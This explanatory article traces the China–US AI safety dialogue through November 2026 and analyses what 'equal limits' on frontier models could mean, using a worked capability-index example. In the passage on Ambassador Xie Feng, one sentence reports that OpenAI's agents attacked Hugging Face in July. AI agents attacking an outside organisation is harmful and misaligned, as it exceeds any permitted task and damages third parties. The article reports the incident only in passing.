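# China–US AI safety talks and the demand that limits bind both countries' models equally

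## The talks so far, from 2023 to November 2026

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and then the talks lapsed for two years. Donald Trump and Xi revived them at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, and discussed AI again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. As of early December 2026, no public text explains what the guardrails would forbid or whether they would bind both countries' models equally.

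A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the examples in May 2026. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or alter it and no one can recall it. *Compute* is the processing power, supplied by advanced chips, that a developer uses to train or run a model. It is often counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Export controls* are the US rules that restrict the sale or rental of these chips to Chinese users. In November 2026 the best processor that Chinese buyers could get under an approved licence was Nvidia's H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.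 A *readout* is a government's published account of a meeting. No signed AI agreement is public, so readouts are most of the evidence for what the two sides have agreed.

### Woodside and Geneva, 2023–2024

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in nearby San Francisco. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through talks between their governments. The first of those talks took place six months later.

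According to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing from the think tank Asia Society, the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with the American side led by the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. China's foreign ministry put its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs in charge, which handles general relations with Washington, rather than its Department of Arms Control.

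Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The Chinese account partly supports this. A China Radio report, carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa as *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, described a deep, professional and constructive exchange on technological risks and global governance. It added that Beijing had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector.

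Analysts mostly attribute the meeting's lack of results to who attended, though they disagree on who that was. Asia Society argues that the channel was staffed by generalist diplomats and security officials, badly lacked technical expertise, and therefore did not survive the change of administration in Washington. According to Singer, the Americans did bring experts. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also trace the stall to the make-up of the delegations, and want each side to pair senior officials with specialists. These accounts are not far apart, since a delegation can include specialists and still have leaders with no power over what an AI company releases. But staffing explains the end of the channel in 2025 better than it explains the meeting's lack of results. If one side wanted to talk about catastrophic misuse and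 the other about chips, better-qualified delegates would still have had different agendas.

Biden and Xi reached one understanding later in 2024, when they affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls the period after the Geneva session a two-year freeze. The State Department's envoy post disappeared in the transition to Trump's second term, so there was no envoy to call a second meeting.

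### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Singer notes that by then the new frontier models had found software vulnerabilities that human experts had missed for decades, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale. The White House had also recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal US technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI agent tool, according to AFP in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

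Bessent told CNBC on 14 May, during the visit, that the world's "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", and mentioned a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said in reply to a reporter's question that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced a dialogue at that point, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and Asia Society still found no parallel American statement when it published its briefing some weeks later.

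On the substance the accounts scarcely overlap:

- *Scope.* Bessent described talks aimed at halting the spread of powerful models to non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no scope. Guo spoke of promoting "the development and governance of AI", and Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested before the summit that the two countries hold a "race to the top" on safety.
- *Timetable.* Bessent expected a first session within four to eight weeks. Beijing confirmed no date.
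- *Chips.* Trump told reporters on the flight home that AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 had both been on the agenda, The Next Web reported. Yet CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no explicit mention of the contest over technology in either government's meeting readout.

In May, the White House wrote in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that the countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" on the basis of fairness and reciprocity. Chinese officials have since used nearly the same wording, usually with "respect" added at the front. The wording bears on equal limits, but it covers the whole relationship, including tariffs and farm goods, and nobody on either side has said publicly what reciprocity would require of an AI developer. The summit's more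 concrete product, a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", seems to exclude AI, advanced semiconductors and export controls, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent's eight weeks ended in the second week of July without a session. That month Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the US side in talks in September, and that the other participants, the agenda and the location were still undecided. In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the coming session as the first official one devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return to office.

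The meeting that followed, in New York on Sunday 20 September, appears to have been less exclusively about AI. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, which met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described the day as consultations on economic and trade issues and mentioned AI only in its closing sentence, which China Daily printed in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). That sentence doesn't show whether AI had its own session or was an item at the end of the trade agenda. Bessent was pleased with the day, judging by CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). He had focused on setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

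Trump lowered expectations in the days before the summit. At the United Nations on 22 September, he repeated his opposition to regulating AI and proposed renaming it "super intelligence", or SI, which he called more accurate. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes his social media post, in which he wrote that SI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same.

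According to Xinhua's readout of the White House talks of 24 September, which Yicai reprinted in *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should each play to their strengths and stop guarding against each other. He said that they could continue their AI dialogue and should jointly prevent misuse of the technology, and that humans must keep it under control. Trump replied, according to the same readout, that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

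The White House released its fact sheet late on 25 September, and China published an eight-point list of outcomes the next day. Lianhe Zaobao quotes the list's AI passage in *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法*. This was the only one of the three 2026 summits after which both governments put AI commitments in writing, so the two texts can be compared line by line.

| Point | US fact sheet, as reported by Berkowitz | Chinese texts, as printed by Lianhe Zaobao and Yicai |
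|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China–US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Purpose | To meet on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |
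| Human control | No such line | Xi: humans must keep control of the technology |

In the first four rows, the two columns are nearly translations of each other. The difference over the date may come from the reporting, since Mint's account of the fact sheet puts the next exchange in November, as the Chinese text does. Neither column limits what a developer may build or release, and Berkowitz pointed out that even the incident channel came without a definition of an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although the analysts it cited saw some value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

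The new term for artificial intelligence caused a small public dispute. The White House presented it as a term both presidents had agreed to use, and The Korea Times included that claim in the summary of *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump himself wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" it. When reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry, a spokesperson said that China attaches importance to the US position and respects its choice of term, according to Global Times' English-language report, *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). China's own texts, however, kept using "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* noted that Beijing had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's description of the conversation.

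The administration uses "SI" to mean AI. Specialists, however, generally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, and Asia Society's briefing lists it among future developments. A pledge about "SI incidents" could therefore cover every chatbot failure or nothing that exists today, depending on the definition. This ambiguity is a nuisance for a hotline, but a rule restricting models would first need an agreed definition in both English and Chinese.

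### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' coming meeting at the APEC summit would advance a "new" dialogue on superintelligence. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department issued rules against remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

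Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xinhua's account, as published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), devotes about a sentence to AI. Xi said China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. The Chinese side also recorded an agreement to draw up an action plan for the "strategic stability" relationship as a whole. In the Chinese account that 24 Chasa published as *Доналд Тръмп*, Trump said he wanted to widen cooperation in agricultural products, energy and AI, which presents AI as an area for more trade.

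The White House appears to have issued no fact sheet on Shenzhen, so the American account consists of what Trump and Bessent told the press. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulated on safety grounds and would work together on reasonable rules, as UDN reported in *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. On 20 November he told reporters at the White House that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and so he and Xi had agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would look like, when the two governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply to each country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump said the leaders "didn't get into definitions". Bessent said the same day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in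 military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The November accounts differ far more than the September texts did. Trump announced joint rules, while Xinhua's readout mentions communication and coordination but no rules. For now, Trump's statement is the only basis for the claim that guardrails were agreed, and Beijing's published account neither repeats that claim nor rules it out. Xi called for human control of AI in almost the same words in September and November, so China's stated position appears to have changed little between the two meetings.

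Trump's announcement also seems at odds with his warning at the Shenzhen gathering the day before that regulation could hamper innovation, which Euronews covered in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he objects to a worldwide regime but would accept an arrangement between two powers, as his phrase "the two of us" suggests. The guardrails are harder to reconcile with his wish, eight weeks earlier, to leave the matter exactly where it was. He may have changed his mind in between. The KJZZ report, from the US broadcaster NPR, mentions a run of technology outages in the United States that ended with Trump replacing the White House's cyber director, though nobody has shown that the outages prompted the announcement. He may also have been speaking loosely, in a briefing that ranged from Iran to the Nobel Peace Prize. Without a text, we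 cannot tell which explanation is right, and it would be a mistake to treat "joint guardrails" as a settled American position.

If China likes the phrase, its reason may differ from Trump's. Guo said after the September summit that dialogue with Washington was an "important pathway" for AI governance and, in the same answer, that the United Nations should have the central role. Both remarks appear in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump seems to want guardrails for the two countries instead of global rules, while Beijing presents the bilateral talks as a way towards global rules.

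### The exchange due in November

Both September texts promised another session of the dialogue by or in November. No public record shows that it took place as a separate meeting. Neither government published a date, a list of participants or a readout, and press reports up to early December don't mention a session. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, where the principal negotiators on both sides were present, or the two governments may count the presidents' own hour of talks as the exchange. VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, had expected the round "around or during" the APEC summit, which fits either possibility.

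Beijing publicised working-level trade meetings with Washington that same month, which makes the silence about AI talks more significant. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade had held its inaugural meeting by video on 13 November. It then reported a two-day session of the board's agriculture working group in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, which A News covered in *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The specialists VOA interviewed had set a low bar for November and would have counted an exchange of information about recent incidents, safety practices and the two sides' views of the risks as a success. There is no public sign that this happened either. The presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

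The missing session also makes it harder to say which meeting was the "first" AI dialogue, and sources disagree. China Radio and Asia Society say it was Geneva in 2024. Reuters described the September talks as the first under Trump's second term, and the first of that term on AI alone. Yeni Şafak, citing the US administration, called the November talks "inaugural", and Bessent was still speaking of a "new" dialogue on 10 November. The governments' own wording contributed to the confusion. They agreed to "launch" a dialogue in May and to "establish" one in September, yet the September texts also referred to its "next" session. The simplest ordering is that Geneva was the first official session of any kind and New York the first under Trump, with AI attached to a trade meeting. The forum that the two sides named in September has yet to hold a publicly recorded session.

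### Who runs the talks, and why it matters

The Treasury leads the dialogue on the US side. According to Asia Society, Bessent was given the role because he was already running the trade negotiations, which led to the AI talks, and because he has a long-standing interest in AI. His department has not traditionally played a part in AI policy, and few of its staff work on the dialogue. The government's experts in testing frontier models work elsewhere, chiefly at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI examines models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others under voluntary arrangements, and it can make recommendations but has no power to forbid anything. Its standing inside the administration is shaky. The White House pushed out its new head four days into the job in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication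 of its evaluations. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, but they have no announced part in the dialogue.

He Lifeng, who leads for China, is also the country's trade negotiator. The foreign ministry, which ran the Geneva session, now mostly explains the talks to the press. The cyberspace regulator, the industry and science ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the security ministries and the army also each have some claim to authority over AI. According to an Asia Society paper, no Chinese body has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models. When Reuters sought comment on the planned talks in July, it faxed the planning commission, the cyberspace regulator, the industry and foreign ministries and the State Council, and none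 of them replied immediately.

For the American delegation in Shenzhen, UDN names Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Bessent, Greer, the White House aides Stephen Miller and Dan Scavino, and Ambassador David Perdue. With Xi it lists, among others, the senior party official Cai Qi, He Lifeng, Foreign Minister Wang Yi, Finance Minister Lan Fo'an and Zheng Shanjie, who heads the planning commission. These officials can commit their governments, but neither list includes anyone whose job is to evaluate models, or the head of China's cyberspace regulator or its industry ministry. Such omissions are normal for a presidential meeting, but they help explain how the two leaders could agree on guardrails without discussing definitions. Deciding which models a rule would cover and what level of capability would trigger it requires specialists on both sides who have permission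 to talk to each other.

The choice of ministry also affects the bargain. Diplomats from an arms-control department would treat AI as a question of strategic stability, an approach that Asia Society suspects may not withstand the commercial interests at stake. Trade negotiators have more authority than the Geneva delegations had, mainly because Bessent is close to Trump, but they are already negotiating tariffs and market access, and chips could easily enter the discussion. Singer wants Washington to refuse any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI talks entirely. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told AFP that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. The governments have nevertheless given both AI and chip exports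 to the same pair of negotiators.

American officials also disagree about selling US chips to China. Lutnick, whose department writes the export controls, has favoured sales, while Bessent takes a more hawkish view. NPR reports that Trump has acknowledged both positions. If a Chinese negotiator asked Bessent for chips in exchange for a limit on models, the request would go to an official whose department does not write the controls and who may be less willing than Lutnick to loosen them.

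## Who asks for equal limits, and what "equal" can mean

Neither the United States nor China has published a statement that it will limit its frontier models only if the other accepts the same limits. That condition is inferred from statements by Trump, Bessent, Chinese officials and Chinese state media since May 2026. The inference is fairly safe for the United States, because Trump has come close to stating the condition. It is weaker for China, because its officials speak of fairness and reciprocity in the relationship as a whole, and the sharper remarks about AI come from commentators.

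### The American version

In a CBS interview on 6 November 2026, Ross Douthat asked Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI in order to beat China (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). Trump answered that the risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails", but he opposed any rules that would put the country in "a deep second position". He added that "China has no guardrails, by the way" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). Until then he had preferred to let technology companies police themselves, and The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* interpreted the interview as a sign of some openness to safeguards.

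Trump's condition is about staying ahead of China, so "equal limits" slightly overstates what he asked for. He would presumably accept a rule that slowed China more than America, and he would have reason to refuse an identical rule if it let China catch up. In the same interview he put China "one year behind us", according to the longer quotation in Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). If he is right, the United States could slow down alone for some months and still be first, though he didn't draw this conclusion.

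The worry predates the interview. In September, ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that Trump did not want to give up America's lead in AI to China. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* reported that officials who wanted stronger safety measures were arguing at the time with colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation.

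Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* gives two reasons why Washington would want China bound as well. First, if the US government reviews the most capable American models before release, their releases slow down and Chinese developers catch up faster. A similar review in China would keep the US from being "the only side hitting the brakes". Second, if American companies restrict a dangerous model while a Chinese developer leaves an equivalent one open, terrorists and criminals can use the Chinese one instead. Unlike the first reason, the second doesn't depend on either country caring who is ahead, and it gives China the same reason to want limits on American models.

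Both China and the United States have rules that apply to AI, though each side tends to regard the other as unregulated. Developers in China must file their models with the authorities and comply with content rules. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider their own system fairly comprehensive and think the United States is the one that lacks a basic federal framework. American experts reply that California has a law on frontier models, SB 53, and that federal consumer-protection and cybersecurity rules already apply to AI.

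Trump has a better case if he means the safety practices of frontier developers. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites a count by the research group Concordia AI in which only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year. She also doubts that China is what makes American companies hurry, and thinks the strongest pressure on them has come from one another. If she is right, a limit shared with China would remove only part of their reason to race.

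Bessent's wording is milder. In his New York speech of 10 November he said he wanted "a constructive relationship on the basis of balance and reciprocity", The Straits Times reported. He was describing the whole relationship, and most of his examples came from trade. He argued that the United States must produce more of what it consumes and China must consume more of what it produces, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026). Reciprocity in that sense means that the two countries make opposite changes, so it is a poor guide to a rule on models that both would have to obey.

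The Board of Trade is to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Because the goods are valued in dollars, negotiators can match soybeans against machinery of equal value. They have no agreed unit for comparing limits on AI.

### The Chinese version

Guo Jiakun attached no condition when he confirmed the dialogue in May, judging by Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A 1 June commentary in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, was more pointed. It described AI as a new frontier for cooperation and warned against an "iron curtain" dividing the technology between rival camps. It also accused "some people" in the United States of politicising AI and using it as a weapon through bans on investment, controls on chip exports and curbs on cloud computing, according to the Nepali news site Online Khabar. What appears to be the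 English version, People's Daily Online's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*, calls for cooperation based on mutual respect and for an end to zero-sum thinking.

The research firm Trivium China summed up its interpretation of the commentary in a headline, *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). That reading is reasonable, but Beijing did not enforce any such conditions. He Lifeng went to New York in September while the chip controls were still in place.

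Later articles in the party press repeated the complaint. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and raising barriers to cooperation. In September, according to a summary by the Indian outlet Aaj Tak, a *People's Daily* commentary said that AI is no great power's monopoly and called for an environment free of discrimination. The commentary appeared under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which the party often uses for its views on foreign policy. Its call for non-discrimination comes close to a demand for equal treatment, but it applied to the whole field of AI, including who may sell and use it.

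Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, used the phrase closest to Trump's "joint guardrails" about seven weeks before Trump's remark. In a *Newsweek* interview published at the end of September, he said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). He also defended open-weight models, arguing that openness does not create insecurity. He pointed out that Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, had used a Chinese open-weight model to stop the attack. The joint brakes he has in mind therefore probably don't include a limit on open weights.

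In November, at the dinner where Bessent spoke, Xie repeated the phrase "respect, fairness and reciprocity", as quoted in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). The Chinese word for reciprocity, 对等, also implies that two parties meet as equals. The same article uses it to describe the matching $30 billion tariff cuts. Neither Xie nor Bessent applied the word to limits on models.

The most explicit call for equal limits is an opinion article published in *Global Times* in the autumn by the director of a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University. He discussed a suggestion by Robert Rubin, a former US treasury secretary, that the two countries learn from Cold War arms control. He accepted the comparison in part and listed "accepting reciprocal constraints" among the principles that carry over. But he feared that Washington would use the language of arms control to "package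 unilateral constraints and entrench existing technological disparities in international rules". *Global Times* belongs to the *People's Daily* group and does not print such pieces against the party's wishes, but an opinion article does not commit the government to anything.

Xi has stayed more general. Thorbecke quotes him in July opposing "placing one country's security over that of others". She also cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Geopolitechs traces this suspicion to a theory held by some Chinese observers that the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails to constrain others when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is large. On this theory, an American offer of guardrails is evidence that the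 United States thinks its lead is shrinking.

Some American politicians have a similar suspicion. In September Trump told a Los Angeles audience by phone that fears about AI were a hoax, and that people who attacked the technology were playing into the hands of others, possibly including China. ChinaTechNews reports that some lawmakers, including Senator Ted Cruz, worry about a covert Chinese campaign to turn Americans against AI. Some people in each capital therefore think that talk of AI safety helps the rival, and someone who believes that would naturally demand that any limit apply to both countries.

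Li Yan, who directs a technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, described the result in HK01 as a prisoner's dilemma. The louder the calls to brake, she wrote, the faster everyone moves, and neither side will pause alone for fear of losing the initiative in computing, military AI and industrial standards. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to stop is worthless unless somebody can enforce it. A more hopeful possibility is what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side would rather stop if it were sure the other had stopped, and races only because it isn't sure. The statements on both sides fit either game. Thorbecke seems to assume something like the assurance game, since she thinks enough visibility into what the other side is doing could keep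 suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

### Limits that already apply to China alone

Chinese officials judge any new limit against those Washington already imposes on China. The oldest and most important are the export controls on advanced chips. The Commerce Department introduced the present system in October 2022, mainly on the grounds that China could use the chips in its military and weapons programmes. Preserving the American lead in AI has since become at least as prominent in the debate. Opinions differ on how well the controls work. According to Geopolitechs, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has argued that they slowed Chinese developers at first, but that the developers then adapted through better software and workarounds.

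Companies barred from importing a chip could get around the controls by renting the same chip by the hour in a data centre abroad and training their models over the internet. The rules that the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 seek to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips outside the United States and from obtaining processors through Singapore and several other countries, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The American reasoning is that controlling shipments does little if buyers can rent the chips instead. The politics had also shifted, because Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier that month.

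Beijing replied the next day. The Ministry of Commerce expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition", said the rules ran counter to what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. Guo called the rules "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was regulating what companies do in other countries. The complaint carried more weight because Xi was due to receive Trump two days later and the trade truce between the two countries runs out in January.

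Washington has also restricted the use of Chinese models. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their IT systems. The United States justifies such measures on national security grounds, and the Chinese foreign ministry answered that Washington was overstretching the concept.

A month later Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder step, which would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage reliance on Chinese AI without a ban that might anger the industry or China. Global Times covered the proposal at length. In April, Republican leaders of two House committees had already opened an investigation into the use of Chinese models by Airbnb and by Anysphere, which makes the coding tool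 Cursor. Airbnb replied that it uses only a few such models, all open-source, and runs them through American providers that keep its data separate.

That reply addresses one American worry, that data could end up in China. It does little to address another worry, described by ChinaTechNews, that China is flooding the market with free models to undercut American companies and make users dependent on systems linked to Beijing. The models are popular. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks. In November, Chinese models were the four most used over thirty days on OpenRouter, a marketplace of AI models for developers.

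The Chinese complaint is strongest on chips, because no comparable rule rations the computing power of American developers. It is weaker on DeepSeek, because a government that chooses its own software does not limit what anyone else may build. China imposes restrictions too. Beijing blocked a purchase by Meta this spring, and Nvidia needed approval from both Beijing and Washington to sell H200 chips in China, according to ChinaTechNews. China also has leverage in rare earths, where Greer was still pressing He Lifeng in November to honour past commitments.

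These American measures all restrict what Chinese developers can buy and who may use their products. None forbids a Chinese company to build or publish a model of a given capability. A joint guardrail might, so the two sides will disagree about the starting point. An American negotiator can treat the export controls as a separate matter and ask both countries to accept a new limit from today. A Chinese negotiator can answer that China already faces a limit and that an equal arrangement has to take it into account. Neither position is unreasonable, and they lead to different agreements even if both sides sincerely want equality.

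### Five meanings of "equal"

Negotiators who agree on the starting point still have to choose among at least five things that "equal" could mean.

- **Equal wording.** The same rule applies to both countries, whatever its effects on each.
- **Common ceiling.** Both countries may advance to the same level of capability and no further.
- **Simultaneous halt.** Both countries stop where they stand on the same day.
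- **Equal slowdown.** Both countries cut their rate of progress by the same fraction.
- **Equal burden.** Both countries give up about as much, by some agreed measure.

If the two countries were level and advancing at the same speed, these would nearly coincide. They come apart because one country is ahead.

Equal wording is the easiest kind of equality to write into a treaty, but it shows the least about how the limits would affect each country. If a treaty banned publishing the weights of models above a certain capability, China would bear nearly all of the burden, because most leading American developers already keep their weights private, while the Chinese industry has built much of its reach by publishing them. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would restrict American developers first, because they have more and better chips. Chinese developers might not reach the cap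 for years.

### A worked example

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In this illustration, the leading country scores 167 on the index and both countries gain 15 points a year. The follower is six months behind, or 7.5 points, so it scores 159.5. Published estimates of China's real lag vary. The lag in years is always the gap in points divided by the points the follower gains in a year.

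| Rule | Leader after one year | Follower after one year | Gap in points | Lag in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 182 | 174.5 | 7.5 | 6 months |
| Common ceiling of 170 | 170 | 170 | 0 | None |
| Simultaneous halt | 167 | 159.5 | 7.5 | As long as the halt lasts |
| Both halve their rate | 174.5 | 167 | 7.5 | 12 months |
| Leader alone halves its rate | 174.5 | 174.5 | 0 | None, and the follower then moves ahead |

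A ceiling of 170 stops the leader after about ten weeks. The follower has 10.5 points to climb and reaches the ceiling after a little over eight months. This rule favours the follower because it lets it draw level. It also shifts the competition from capability to price and adoption. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry expert quoted by Global Times, argues that Chinese models are already competitive in those areas, because businesses care more about service quality and affordability once a model is in practical use.

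The gap would still close under a higher ceiling, only later. If the ceiling were 200, the leader would reach it after 2.2 years and the follower after 2.7. A shortage of chips could slow the follower. If export controls cut its gains to 10 points a year, it would still reach 170, but in just over a year instead of eight months.

A halt favours the leader because it freezes the gap at 7.5 points for as long as it lasts. The follower would otherwise have reached 167 in six months. The start date also matters, because real progress comes in steps as new models arrive. A country that expects to finish a big training run in March will not want to stop in February, and announcing the date well in advance encourages both sides to speed up before it.

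Halving both countries' rates of improvement is neutral in points but favours the leader in time. The gap stays at 7.5 points, but each country now gains only 7.5 points a year, so the follower needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's current level. The leader's advantage is bigger if the follower had been catching up. If the follower had been improving by 18 points a year and the leader by 15, the follower would have drawn level in two and a half years. With both rates halved, it would need five.

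This result could reverse if the follower is six months behind because it learns from the leader's published work and products, including by distillation. The follower's speed would then depend on the leader's, and the lag might settle at six months again after the slowdown. Six months of progress at half speed is 3.75 points, so the capability gap would halve. Whether an equal slowdown helps the leader therefore depends partly on why the follower is behind, which nobody knows with much confidence.

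The last row of the table shows the outcome Trump fears. If the leader alone halves its rate, the follower catches up after one year and leads by 7.5 points after two. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in six months. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts say that if the United States is truly worried about frontier AI, it should first address the problem at home. One version of this, in which the leader stops first and waits for the follower, is equivalent to a common ceiling of 167.

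Using the same numbers, suppose an equally worded rule requires every new model above 165 to wait three months for a safety review before release. For about four months, the rule affects only the leader, because the follower has not reached 165 yet, and the leader's advantage in released models shrinks from six months to three. Once the follower passes 165, its own releases wait as well, and the lag returns to six months. If the follower never adopts the rule, the leader permanently loses those three months of its advantage. Geopolitechs describes this situation from Washington's point of view.

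Whether a limit burdens both countries equally depends on what one counts. One measure is the progress each country gives up. Without any limit, the leader and the follower would each gain 30 points over two years. Both would give up all 30 under the halt and 15 under the slowdown, so by this measure those burdens are equal. The ceiling of 170 is unequal, because the leader would give up 27 points and the follower 19.5. To equalize the loss, the treaty would have to allow the leader 170 and the follower only 162.5, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese government signing that.

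If we instead measure loss of position, the leader loses nothing under the halt, while the follower loses its chance to catch up. Under the ceiling, the leader loses its whole lead. Measuring lost revenue or lost military advantage would change the answer again. Beijing would also count the chips it cannot buy as a loss.

The example treats each country as a single developer progressing at a steady rate, which neither country is. The index also doesn't measure danger. A ceiling of 170 comes too late if models can do serious harm at 169, even if it binds both countries equally, and it gives up a good deal of safe progress if the danger starts at 180.

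### Which meaning each side could accept

Given these results, the two sides' statements exclude more than they first seem to. Trump is unlikely to volunteer for a common ceiling. His refusal of "a deep second position" does not strictly exclude one, since a tie is not second place, but he also says that the United States is "leading number one" and means to keep it there. The Fudan scholar's objection to entrenching existing disparities rules out a simultaneous halt, and probably an equal slowdown as well. If both men mean what they say, Trump would reject the common ceiling that the scholar would accept most easily, and the scholar would reject the halt that would suit Trump best.

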